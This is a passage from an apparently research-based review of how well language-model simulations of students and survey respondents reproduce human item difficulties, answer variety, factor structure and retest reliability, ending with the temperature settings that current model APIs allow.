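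The contrast between pools A and B appears in the typical errors from real data. GPT-3.5's error was 1.90. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider this too large for practical use in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, because the human difficulties only run from −2 to 2. Llama 2 had a smaller error, 1.37, but its difficulties did not correlate with the human ones. Repeatedly sampling one model can easily make difficulty estimates too extreme. If a model gets an item right in 149 of 150 answer sets, the Rasch model places that item about 5 units below the model's ability, even if a third of the students get it wrong.

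### Mixing the six models

Answer sets differed more between models than within each model, so combining the models produces a wider pool. With equal numbers of answer sets from all six, the law of total variance gives a spread of 0.84, close to the students' 0.98. Differences between models account for three quarters of the pool's variance.

However, most of the widening comes from Llama 2. Without it, the spread of the equal mixture falls to 0.55, slightly less than that of GPT-3.5 alone. Llama 2 fills the lower end of the ability scale, but the difficulty of items for Llama 2 was unrelated to their difficulty for students. Adding a weak model can therefore bring a pool's distribution of ability closer to that of humans without making its mistakes more like theirs.

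Liu and colleagues tested a more careful mixture. For each of 50 students, they found the most similar answer set from any model, and noted how often each model supplied the match. GPT-3.5 supplied 36% of the matches. Llama 2 came second, apparently with 30% (the paper prints 3%, but the shares only add up to 100% with 30%). They then drew 100 answer sets in these proportions and estimated the item difficulties again:

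| Answer sets | Correlation | Rank correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.90 |
| Mixture of models | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.78 |
| 50 students | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Students and models, half each | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

The mixture's abilities resembled the students' more closely than any one model's did, but its item difficulties were hardly better than those from GPT-3.5 alone. Adding synthetic answers to those of the 50 students improved the order of the items by difficulty but increased the error. The same 50 students had helped to determine the human difficulties used as the standard, so 50 new students would probably have agreed with it a little less.

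### Temperature fitted to human answers

Säuberli and colleagues tested how human-like a higher temperature can make a model's answers. They used 18 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and 1,053 multiple-choice items: 549 on reading, history and economics from the US national assessment, and 504 from Cambridge English reading tests. They recorded the probability each model gave to the letters A to D rather than sampling answers. They averaged these probabilities over four orders of the options so that a bias toward one letter would not distort the results.

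They then fitted the temperature to the human answers, separately for each model and for each subject and school grade, or level of English, so the match is a best case, as noted in the first section.

The baseline for judging the result used no information about individual items except the answer key. It gave the right option the same probability on every item and divided the rest equally among the wrong ones. A few very large models significantly beat this baseline on the easiest Cambridge items, but no model did so on any other set. After fitting, the models were about as uncertain as people on average, but their uncertainty was distributed differently.

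The wrong options account for much of the mismatch. On the shirt item, many people might choose 48 and almost nobody 32. If a model gives both a very low probability, a higher temperature makes both more likely, but it does not add the information that 48 is the more tempting mistake. Smaller models made more mistakes, but using them did not solve this problem either.

The models' probabilities were also poor predictors of which items people would find hard. On the easiest Cambridge items, the correlation between a model's probability for the right answer and the share of people who chose it ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Correlations were generally weaker in the national assessment and varied widely by subject and grade. On some history items for fourth graders, several models were significantly more confident when the item was harder for an average pupil. This could happen if a fact that few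 nine-year-olds have learned is common in the models' training data.

Säuberli and colleagues also found that the models, particularly those of similar size, resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Pooling many models would therefore average out some individual quirks but keep their shared mistakes.

### Three levels of proficiency for 42 models

Chen and colleagues tested roles more directly, using 793 items from the same Cambridge collection. The items belong to 120 reading tasks at four levels of English, from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the highest). Cambridge had already tried the items on learners and published each item's discrimination.

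The 42 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5. Each answered every item with no role and in each of the three proficiency roles. The low-proficiency prompt described "a weak student with low-level English proficiency", and the other two changed only the description of the level. The models reasoned step by step at temperature 0.

If the roles worked, accuracy would rise from the low role to the medium one and again to the high one. This happened for only 8 of the 42 models. Three scores can fall in six orders, so about 7 models would show this order by chance, ignoring ties. The average gap between the high and low roles was 0.56 percentage points, or between four and five items out of 793. That gap was statistically detectable but far too small to represent people with different levels of English.

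The assigned role barely changed the accuracy of the strongest model, GPT-5.5, which answered 96.1% of the items correctly as a weak student and 96.3% as a good one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the intended pattern. Its accuracy rose from 83.2% as a weak student to 85.9% and then 88.9% as a good one, but it reached 91.8% with no role, so even the good-student role lowered its score.

The roles changed the median model's answers on 23% of the items, but most of these changes must have cancelled out in the averages. Chen and colleagues did not include control paraphrases, so some of the changes may be due to wording rather than proficiency.

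### Where the useful variation came from

Chen and colleagues used the same answers to predict which items separate strong readers from weak ones. For each item, they calculated the correlation across synthetic respondents between a correct answer and the number of other items answered correctly at the same level of English. They then ranked the items by this correlation and compared the ranking with one based on how well the items discriminated among human test takers.

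They made the comparison within each level because human discrimination falls from an average of 0.41 at B1 to 0.24 at C2. A method that knew only an item's level would appear to predict discrimination across the whole collection, but it could not help anyone choose between two B1 items. The rank correlations within levels were:

| Response pool | Respondents | Rank correlation with human discrimination |
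|---|---|---|
| 42 models, no role | 42 | 0.210 |
| 42 models, low proficiency | 42 | 0.218 |
| 42 models, medium proficiency | 42 | 0.187 |
| 42 models, high proficiency | 42 | 0.214 |
| One model, all four prompts (average) | 4 | −0.006 |
| 42 models, one random prompt each (average) | 42 | 0.211 |
| 42 models, all four prompts | 168 | 0.231 |

Different models without roles produced almost all of the correlation, while one model with four prompts produced none. The two results are not quite comparable, because a correlation across only four respondents is very noisy. A strong model may also get an item right under all four prompts, and Chen and colleagues had to set the discrimination of such items to zero. A pool of four different models would have been a fairer comparison.

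The other results are better evidence against the roles. Adding the remaining prompts to a pool with one random prompt per model quadrupled its size but raised the correlation only from 0.211 to 0.231. Some of the random pools of 42 had correlations above 0.231. Chen and colleagues also measured how sensitive each item was to the change of role, and found no relation to how well the item discriminated among human test takers (−0.039, 95% confidence interval −0.113 to 0.039). If the low-proficiency role had imitated weak readers, the items it affected most should have been those that weak readers fail and strong readers pass.

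Differences between models are informative because stronger models, like stronger readers, tend to succeed both on a given item and on the rest of the test. But models also differ in architecture and training data, and Chen and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences from those of ability. Leaving out one model family at a time gave correlations between 0.169 and 0.253, so the correlation depends somewhat on which models an evaluator includes.

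The models' wrong answers resembled people's only to a limited extent. The wrong options that the models chose most often tended to be popular with people too (a correlation of 0.315). But the correlation was only 0.086 for whether an option attracted weaker test takers more than stronger ones.

A correlation of 0.231 has some practical value. If a developer used the full pool to select the 20% of items that looked least discriminating, the selection would contain 41% of the items with a human discrimination of 0.2 or less. About one in four selected items would be that weak, twice the rate in the whole collection. This could help a reviewer decide which items to check first, but it couldn't replace a trial with human test takers.

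Pooling answers from different models doesn't guarantee accurate item difficulties either. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a Rasch model was fitted to the answers of 65 language models. The resulting difficulties correlated at only 0.35 with the human ones, well below the 0.83 for GPT-3.5 alone on the algebra test, so the subject and the items matter as well as the number of models.

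### What temperature 0 and short roles leave open

The Cambridge experiment tested only one version of role prompting. Temperature 0 can hide a large difference between roles, as in the earlier example where 51% and 99% chances of success both became 100%. Repeated answers at a higher temperature might have shown a larger gap between the roles, although the effect is harder to predict here because the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

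Chen and colleagues kept the descriptions short to test whether a model could infer what low proficiency implies. Telling it to make certain kinds of mistakes would have lowered its score more reliably, but then the prompt's author would have determined the pattern of mistakes.

Strong models may have trouble following an instruction to answer like a weaker student. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reviews earlier attempts and finds that the most capable models were the least able to suppress their knowledge. It describes the alternative of using models of different strengths to represent students of different abilities. Acquaye and colleagues similarly found that models weaker at mathematics were often better at simulating struggling students.

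Roles can have a larger effect when a model judges items instead of answering them. Wang and colleagues asked models to label 1,338 items from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard, either with no role or as a weak, average or good student. Without a role, GPT-5 labeled none of the hard items correctly. As a weak student, it labeled some of them correctly, and its overall accuracy rose from 38% to 49%. In the same role, GPT-4.1 became much better at identifying hard items but worse at identifying easy ones, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 45%. Across all the models, the effects were mixed and mostly small. A role that makes a model rate every item as harder corrects a tendency to underestimate difficulty, but it does not necessarily help the model tell which items are hard.

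### Profiles of particular skills

Richer descriptions might work where a word like "weak" does not. Zhou and colleagues report that Acquaye and colleagues simulated classrooms with four levels of achievement and obtained item difficulties that correlated at 0.75 to 0.82 with the real ones. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the roles were responsible, because GPT-3.5 reached a similar correlation on the algebra test without roles.

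Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with and without detailed student profiles. They used 15 fraction subtraction items that 536 middle school students had answered, and a list of five skills that the items require, such as borrowing from the whole number. Each simulated student had either mastered or not mastered each skill, which gives 32 possible profiles. The researchers described the profile in the prompt with sentences such as "They cannot correctly execute borrowing in fraction subtraction", and asked the model to act as an experienced teacher and predict exactly what the student would write.

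Eight model configurations each simulated 536 students under three conditions, at temperature 1. In the first, the prompt asked for the answers of a typical student and gave no profile. In the second, all 32 profiles were equally likely. In the third, the profiles had the same proportions as among the real students. These are the results for three of the configurations:

| Model | Profiles | Spread of ability | Different answer patterns | Rank correlation of difficulties | Typical error |
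|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 0.96 | 5 | 0.66 | 3.96 |
| | Equal | 0.87 | 133 | 0.83 | 1.40 |
| | Real proportions | 1.19 | 56 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with reasoning | None | 0.22 | 3 | 0.24 | 6.31 |
| | Equal | 0.91 | 52 | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| | Real proportions | 1.16 | 33 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | None | 0.27 | 38 | 0.54 | 4.50 |
| | Equal | 0.31 | 45 | 0.42 | 4.56 |
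| | Real proportions | 0.46 | 48 | 0.48 | 3.78 |
| Human students | | 1.00 | 267 | | |

For the two Gemini models, the profiles greatly reduced the error in the item difficulties and improved their order. This result is much better than the one from the Cambridge roles, and it shows that a strong model can produce wrong answers in a useful pattern when the prompt specifies what the student can't do. Zhou and colleagues point out that raising the temperature would also add variety, but that variety would be unrelated to the skills being tested.

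The profiles did not work for every model. Qwen 3.5 27B's simulated students reached only about average human ability even when they had mastered all five skills, and its ranking of the items by difficulty became slightly less accurate. One version of DeepSeek V3.2 produced simulated students who were too able. They solved almost three more items out of 15 than expected for real students with the same profiles.

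The first row of the table shows that spread alone is not enough to judge a pool. Without profiles, Gemini 3.1 Pro's spread of 0.96 almost matched the students', but its 536 answer sets contained only five different patterns of right and wrong answers, and 64% of the sets were entirely correct. Even with profiles, it produced at most half as many patterns as the real students. People with the same skills make different mistakes, and the models reproduced little of that variety.

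The experiment also gave the models a lot of help. The third condition took its proportions from the same 536 students whose results it was meant to reproduce, so Zhou and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. The second condition did not use those proportions but relied on a list of skills that experts had worked out for this test. The items have been public for decades and may have been in the models' training data. Zhou and colleagues ran each condition only once.

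It is also unclear how much the language models contribute. If a student's profile lists borrowing as a missing skill, a simple rule could mark every item that requires borrowing as wrong. Comparing the models with such a rule would show whether they add anything to the experts' list of skills.

### A benchmark with 1,300 personas

More detail helped far less in Song and Hong's experiment from the first section. They had gpt-oss-120b answer questions about computer and mobile device skills as 1,300 Korean personas, each of which included short accounts of the person's work, family and cultural life. The model almost never chose "not at all".

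On a scale based on real adults' answers, the personas' computer skills were 0.62 times as spread out as the humans', and their mobile device skills were 0.73 times as spread out. The personas' average skill was also too high, by 2.42 units for computers and 0.85 for mobile devices. The middle half of their mobile scores was almost as spread out as the middle half of the human scores, so much of the missing variation in mobile skill was at the extremes.

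The answers were also too predictable. On 12 of the 14 items, they followed the person's overall level of skill more closely than the Rasch model predicts. Song and Hong then generated the answers of 200 personas three times at temperature 1, but this did not make the personas as inconsistent as people. A persona's scores varied only about a third as much as the model fitted to human answers would predict.

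Song and Hong registered three changes in advance that might bring back the missing low scores. They removed an instruction not to rely on stereotypes, reversed the order of the answer options, and added information about the person's devices and internet use, taken from similar people in the survey. The table shows how often each version chose the lowest answer:

| Version | Computer items | Mobile items |
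|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| No instruction about stereotypes | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reversed options | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Information about devices and internet use | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Real adults | 21.5% | 13.7% |

Relevant information helped more than the other changes, but the rate stayed below a tenth of the human one. Part of the problem may be that the original personas contained little about digital skills. Among the 59 oldest and least educated personas, only one description mentioned low ability.

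But missing information can't be the whole explanation. In the version with added information, 25 personas had not used the internet in the past month. Answering as these personas, the model chose "not at all" for 17% of the computer items and the next answer, "not really", for 75%. Real adults who had not used the internet chose "not at all" for 78%. The model's answers seem to reflect the personas' low skill, but it largely avoided the most extreme answer.

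This result also shows that a strong model's difficulty in hiding its knowledge is not the only obstacle. The model only had to report that a person couldn't do something, without solving a problem or making a convincing mistake. However, the benchmark used one model and measured what people say about their skills, so it cannot show how the same personas would perform on a test with right and wrong answers.

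The content of the profiles is a plausible reason for the different results, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate its effect. Zhou and colleagues specified which of the tested skills a student lacked, while Song and Hong mostly described the person's life and left the model to infer the skills. Extra biographical detail can even make the answers more predictable without restoring the differences between individuals, as *Answering the persona, not the person* warns about survey respondents. A developer who wants to use skill profiles needs to know which skills the items require and, for the best results, how common each combination of skills is among the intended test takers. Information about how common they are usually comes from the kind of human data the simulation was supposed to replace.

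## Tests of whether the differences persist

If the prompt "You are a student" turns a model into a weaker test taker, the model should miss mostly the same items when retested in that role, and its answers to related items should correlate as people's do. Evaluators can check for repeated misses by giving the test again. To check the correlations, researchers usually use factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain them. Most of the evidence comes from personality and opinion questionnaires, which have no right answers, so only part of it carries over to tests of ability.

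The spread of the answers can't replace either check. Suppose respondents rate the statements "I make friends easily" and "I enjoy parties" from 1 to 5. In each of these three pools, half of the answers to each statement are 3 and half are 5:

| Pool | Standard deviation | Correlation with a retest | Correlation between statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer is a coin toss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half always answer 5 to both, half always 3 to both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
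| Half always answer 5 and 3, half always 3 and 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Real people would fall somewhere between the first two rows. Respondents in the third pool are perfectly consistent, but those who make friends most easily enjoy parties least, the opposite of what you would expect.

### Early factor analyses

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* used the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire on five traits, including extraversion. The paper's 100 personas produced the variation that a higher temperature had not, but no model's answers separated cleanly into the five traits the way human answers do.

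Measuring the internal consistency of the answers did not reveal this problem, since Llama 2 scored 0.94 with personas, compared with 0.87 for people. But a statistical model in which each trait explains the answers to its own items fitted Llama 2's data very badly, scoring 0.49 on an index where 0.95 is the usual minimum. The fit for the human data was also below the minimum, at 0.79, but rose to 0.90 when each trait had three sub-traits. The same change lowered the fit for GPT-4's data from 0.78 to 0.55.

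On another questionnaire, the models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". People's average scores on the two kinds of item are about the same once the opposite items are reverse-scored, but the models' averages differed by 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on a five-point scale. If some personas agree more readily than others, items can correlate because of their wording, regardless of their content.

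Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, varied the temperature to get a range of answers from each model. They drew 401 temperatures between 0 and 1 for each of three models and collected one set of answers at each temperature. After removing invalid responses, they had 399 sets from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 387 from GPT-4 and 401 from GPT-4 Turbo. They compared these with the answers of 365 people in the UK.

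GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. On a 42-item questionnaire about dark traits, such as sadistic cruelty, the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 showed no sign of a common factor. The remaining questionnaire had 60 items on six traits, and the human answers fitted the expected traits only moderately (0.75 on the same index). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 between traits, and for GPT-4 it found no solution.

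Peereboom and colleagues then estimated the number of factors from the data. They found seven in both the human and the GPT-4 answers, and five in the GPT-3.5 Turbo answers. In the human data, most items grouped with others that measure the same trait. The matching number for GPT-4 is weak evidence of a similar structure, because seven factors can group the items in many different ways. They conclude that the questionnaires do not measure similar traits in people and models.

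Probability theory gives a reason to expect this. For two items X and Y and a temperature T, the law of total covariance, a close relative of the law of total variance, is

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | T)] + Cov(E[X | T], E[Y | T])

If a model draws each answer independently, the first term is zero. Two items can then correlate only because their average answers both change with temperature, and nothing about temperature would make sociable answers go together. In this experiment the prompt contained the questionnaire rather than a single item, so earlier answers could also influence later ones, but that is a different mechanism from a stable trait.

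### The order of the questions

An identical prompt should get nearly identical answers at temperature 0, so a useful retest has to change something that should not affect the answers. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) changed the order of the questions. The study collected more than two million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 71 personality items in 250 different orders at temperature 0, with its earlier answers still in the conversation.

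Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale when the order of the questions changed. For comparison, a model that answers 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.3. This variation matters less when the roles' average answers are further apart. If those averages also had a standard deviation of 0.3, question order would account for half of the variance in the pool.

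Larger models were more consistent, but their scores were also more extreme, which leaves less room for variation. For the four models in the comparison with at least 50 billion parameters, rewording the questions caused more variation than reordering them. Written reasoning usually made answers less consistent because the models gave different justifications in different runs. That comparison used temperature 0.6, so sampling contributed to the variation.

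Answers were more consistent under a Buddhist monk persona than under the default assistant, and less consistent under a persona based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia, so an evaluator can't retest one role and assume that the result holds for the others. A teacher persona raised scores on desirable traits and lowered them on undesirable ones.

Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. This goes further than their evidence, because they had no comparable measurements of how much people's answers change with question order.

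### Variety that comes from inconsistency

Raising the sampling temperature can make a simulated population look more realistic while making each simulated person less realistic. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) show this with three US opinion surveys in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. In the main survey, 622 people answered 14 questions on five issues, including climate, financial regulation and veterans' care, and most answered again ten days later.

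The standard personas specified age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Across the surveys and three models, the simulated respondents' answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. Simulated Democrats rarely departed from the party line, though real Democrats often do on one issue or another. GPT-6.1 Sol, the only closed model, was the most extreme.

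Raising the temperature weakens these correlations, for a reason that psychologists have long known from unreliable tests. If the chance parts of two answers are independent, then

observed correlation = stable correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Reliability is the share of an item's variance that comes from lasting differences between respondents. If people's stable opinions on two issues correlate at 0.375 and each answer has a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.30. A pool of personas with a stable correlation of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.5 also gives 0.30. The personas' opinions are far too closely linked, but the inconsistency of their answers hides this.

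Bang and colleagues therefore measured both properties. The table shows their results for Qwen3.8-27B on the main survey, after they adjusted the answers to match the human distribution within each party. The values in the first two columns are relative to those for people, so 1 is a perfect match. The error is the overall distance between the simulated and human correlations.

| Respondents | Correlation between issues | Retest reliability | Correlation error |
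|---|---|---|---|
| Standard personas | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.65 |
| Standard, higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.48 |
| Standard, very low temperature | 1.66 | 0.94 | 2.54 |
| Personas with stable deviations | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.68 |
| Another sample of people | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Raising the temperature improved the results in the last column but reduced retest reliability to about a third of the human level. Lowering it until the personas were about as consistent as people brought the excessive correlations back.

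Invented life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes had much the same weakness on this model. People switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases over the ten days. Personas given these remedies or a higher temperature switched sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, so a study that interviewed them twice would have reported a change of opinion that never happened.

The personas in the fourth row have stable differences written into their descriptions. Bang and colleagues randomly assigned each one a level of political engagement, priorities among six values, and deviations from the usual views of people with similar politics. Less engaged personas deviated on more issues. One strong Democrat, for example, rarely followed politics and was noticeably more liberal than similar people on bank regulation but noticeably more conservative on taxes.

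The method that did well on both measures then lowers the temperature to the equivalent of 0.15. Without that step, retest reliability on Qwen fell to 0.54. The personas switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human rate, and their reliability was still 90% of the human level when the questions were reworded for the retest.

A longer prompt does not explain the improvement. When Bang and colleagues replaced the political details with hobbies and daily routines in the same format, the correlation error rose to 2.10. In another control, they added the deviations to the answers arithmetically instead of putting them in the prompt. This produced most of the gain on Qwen but almost none on Gemma 4, so how much the language model contributes varies.

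The results on the other models are less clear. Raising the temperature lowered Gemma's relative reliability only from 0.98 to 0.90, because its answers were already so concentrated on one option. Its personas with stable deviations were too consistent, switching sides in just 0.4% of cases. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each deviation to every question on an issue, which made its answers to those questions too similar. After the same adjustment by party, a simple instruction to give mixed views produced a smaller correlation error on that model than the stable deviations did (1.91 against 2.22).

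The method also relies on human data for the adjustment, and its deviations are random. Bang and colleagues aim to reproduce the pattern of opinion in a population, so they do not claim that a persona predicts a particular person's answers.

### What a matched spread leaves untested

*Beyond Persona Prompting*, also from November 2026, treats a higher temperature as a way to match the human spread. Its main models were two small open models with added components trained on the personality answers of 15,775 people, so that five trait scores, rather than persona prompts, steered the answers. The experiment compared nine temperatures from 0.4 to 1.2, using half of the human respondents to choose the best one and the other half to evaluate it.

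The best average temperature was between 1.12 and 1.20 in all four combinations of model and questionnaire. The factor structure hardly changed with temperature, however. The measure of similarity was Tucker's congruence coefficient, where λ_H and λ_S are an item's loadings in the human and synthetic data (a loading shows how strongly an item relates to a factor):

φ = Σ λ_H λ_S / √(Σ λ_H² × Σ λ_S²)

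The coefficient varied by an average of only 0.015 to 0.046 over the whole temperature range. The paper concludes that temperature changes the spread without affecting the structure.

This result need not contradict the opinion surveys, because the coefficient ignores the overall size of the loadings. If three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 in people and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 in the synthetic data, φ is exactly 1. Chance variation that weakens every loading in the same proportion would therefore leave φ unchanged, but it would change the sizes of the correlations, which Bang and colleagues compared.

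The stability check is also limited because it used temperature 1, which is lower than the temperatures that best matched the human spread. Two sets of answers generated from the same 500 sets of trait scores produced scores that correlated at 0.63 to 0.69 on average, but a higher temperature would normally make repeated answers less alike.

This experiment used persona prompts as a comparison, on the smaller model only. Prompts that described the five trait scores in words or numbers gave a congruence of 0.46 to 0.50 on one questionnaire and 0.61 to 0.63 on the other. Without a description, congruence was 0.28 and 0.23. Between two random halves of the human sample, it was at least 0.98. The prompts therefore added some of the right structure, but much less than training did (0.79 to 0.86).

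Even if the answers have the right structure and spread, they may not match the right people. Shuffling the answers to each item among the respondents leaves that item's average and spread unchanged, but removes the correlations between items and any match to individuals.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested that match with people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. After they subtracted the average answer to each question, 61% of the remaining variance was stable. Most of this stable variance was specific to particular questions, beyond a person's general tendency to answer high or low. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of this question-specific part, while the language model, given a detailed description of each person, recovered about a tenth.

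In a related dataset, training GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers raised the typical spread from 63% to 93% of the human level. But the question-specific differences the model captured fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance. An evaluator who looked only at the spread would have called this an improvement. Ahn and colleagues found a similar loss in a second trained model.

### One statement and thirty profiles

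One item in *Plausible but Not Valid*, an August 2026 audit, shows how these problems can occur together: the statement "I don't like changes", answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The audit gave models profiles of Lithuanian employees, which included their age, education, job and how relevant recent changes at work were to them. For the retest, 31 models answered as the same 30 people, 20 times each.

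Eight of the 30 real people answered 1, thirteen answered 2, eight answered 3 and one answered 4, giving an average of 2.07 and a standard deviation of 0.83. GPT-5.4 mini had complete sets of repeats for 28 profiles, and it chose 2 in 552 of its 560 answers. Its average of 1.99 was close to the real people's average, but the profiles' average answers had a standard deviation of only 0.07.

This model gave the same answer almost 99% of the time, but a reliability coefficient for this item would be only about 0.3, because chance accounts for more of the tiny variance in the answers than the profiles do. Raw agreement is high when a model gives every profile the same answer, so a retest should also report how much the answers differ between profiles.

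Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, used all five options, and the standard deviation between its profiles was 0.95, slightly higher than between the real people. However, its answers depended almost entirely on how relevant the person had found the changes (a correlation of −0.94). Among all 263 employees in the survey, that correlation was −0.14. The one person who answered 4 had found the changes highly relevant, and the model answered 2 for her profile in 19 of 20 attempts. Across the 31 models, the average correlation between a profile's answers and the real person's answer was 0.05.

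The differences between profiles in Gemini's answers would pass both a test of spread and a retest. They are stable because the model gets the same description each time and makes the same wrong inference from it.

On complete scales, the models' median retest reliability was 0.87, and 23 of the 31 were at or above the published human figure of 0.78. But by a common criterion, 67% of the pairs of related scales were too closely correlated to count as separate, compared with 33% in people. Telling six models to use the full range and vary their answers like a real person raised the standard deviation across each respondent's answers from 0.82 to 0.99, closer to the human 1.19, but did not improve the match with human correlations.

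The audit also found that a high congruence coefficient can arise by chance. On a work engagement questionnaire, the average coefficient was 0.86, but randomly reassigning the item labels still gave 0.76, and ten of 37 models did no better than chance. *Beyond Persona Prompting* has a much lower chance baseline, so chance is less likely to explain its results.

Changing the temperature from 0 to 1.5 had no clear effect on the audit's overall similarity score. This is weak evidence, since only three of the five models in that experiment used the setting, and each had just 30 profiles. The other two ran at a fixed temperature, but their scores still varied by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

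### What carries over to tests of ability

Some of these problems matter less when items have right answers. A general tendency to agree has no obvious effect on a multiple-choice mathematics question. The order of the items can't affect the answers either if the evaluator asks each one in a new conversation. A model may also answer more consistently when it has learned the relevant fact than when it is asked a personality question, such as whether it enjoys parties.

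Another difference is that personality questionnaires measure several traits, whereas a simple ability test should mostly measure one, so success on any item should predict success on the others. In the data that Ahn and colleagues used, question-specific differences were 8.5 times as large as general ones, but the questions covered many unrelated topics. In a well-designed ability test, the general differences should be much larger relative to the question-specific ones.

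In the Rasch model, the answers of test takers with the same ability are uncorrelated across items. Repeated answers from one model under one role and temperature resemble those of such a group, so their item discriminations should be about zero, apart from chance. More repeats would only bring the estimates closer to zero.

Using a different temperature for each answer set creates correlations between items, but some have the wrong sign. For example, a model might answer two true/false items with one token each. On the first, the logit of the right option is 2 higher than that of the wrong one, and on the second it is 2 lower. At temperature 0.5, the model gets the first right 98% of the time and the second 2% of the time. At temperature 2, it gets them right 73% and 27% of the time. If half of the answer sets come from each temperature, the correlation between success on the two items is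 −0.13.

Under the Rasch model, all items correlate positively with one another among people of varying ability. In the mixed-temperature pool, the items the language model usually gets right correlate positively with one another and negatively with those it usually gets wrong. If most of the test is easy for the language model, the hard items will appear to favour weaker test takers, and a developer might discard good questions.

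Stable differences in ability therefore need another source, as stable differences in opinion do in surveys. The skill profiles that Zhou and colleagues used for fraction problems closely resemble the stable deviations, because they specify what each simulated student can't do. "Weak student" is more like a party label, because the model has to infer the details.

A retest of a student role has to allow for the difficulty of the items. Suppose a model playing a student misses 20 of 100 items in each of two runs. If the misses fell on random items, about four would be the same both times. But suppose ten of the items are so hard that the model misses them under every prompt, and the role causes ten more misses at random among the other 90. About eleven misses would then repeat, even though the role produces no stable weakness. To correct for this, an evaluator can also run the neutral prompt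 and its control paraphrases, and count only the repeated misses on items that the model answers correctly under those prompts.

Passing that test would show that the role has a stable effect, but the model's wrong answers could still differ from those of real students. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* extends this caution to academic exams, which developers design to distinguish between people. A score that predicts what a person can do may not predict the same for a model, and researchers have to establish the similarity between models and people separately for each kind of test.

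## What live model services let evaluators control

To repeat a test, evaluators need the same model at the same setting, and to experiment with temperature, they need a model that lets them change it. They can have both if they run an open model on their own hardware. But many of the strongest models are available only through an API (application programming interface), and the companies that run them decide which settings a request may include.

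### Which models still accept a temperature

According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, users could set the temperature from 0 to 1, with a default of 1, and the company recommended values near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the newer models Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 reject any request with a non-default temperature, and version 1.0 of the company's Python library dropped the parameter in August. Anthropic's current API reference, *Create a Message*, does not list temperature, although the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts it.

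OpenAI has also restricted temperature. GPT-5-mini rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1, according to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept a temperature only when the user turns their reasoning off. Cloud companies that resell models add their own rules. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* and *Request and Response* set out the rules for Amazon's Bedrock service.

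| Model | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Adjustable |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on Bedrock | Adjustable, but not together with top-p |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | Default only |
| Claude Fable 5, on Bedrock | 1 or unset |
| GPT-5-mini | 1 only |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Adjustable only with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No setting |

Control over temperature also depends on which service receives the request. Anthropic's own API returns an error if a request sets a temperature other than the default for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many companies' models, accepts the request but ignores the temperature without a warning. An evaluator who used OpenRouter to compare five temperatures would get five repeats of one setting, and might conclude that temperature has no effect on the model.

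These limits rule out several of the methods in earlier sections. An evaluator can't use greedy decoding on a model fixed at temperature 1, or search for the temperature that gives the best pass@K. In one personality experiment, temperatures above 1 best matched the human spread, but those settings were unavailable on Claude even in 2025. The limits also make models harder to compare, because a study that uses the same temperature for every model has to set it to 1 or leave some models out.

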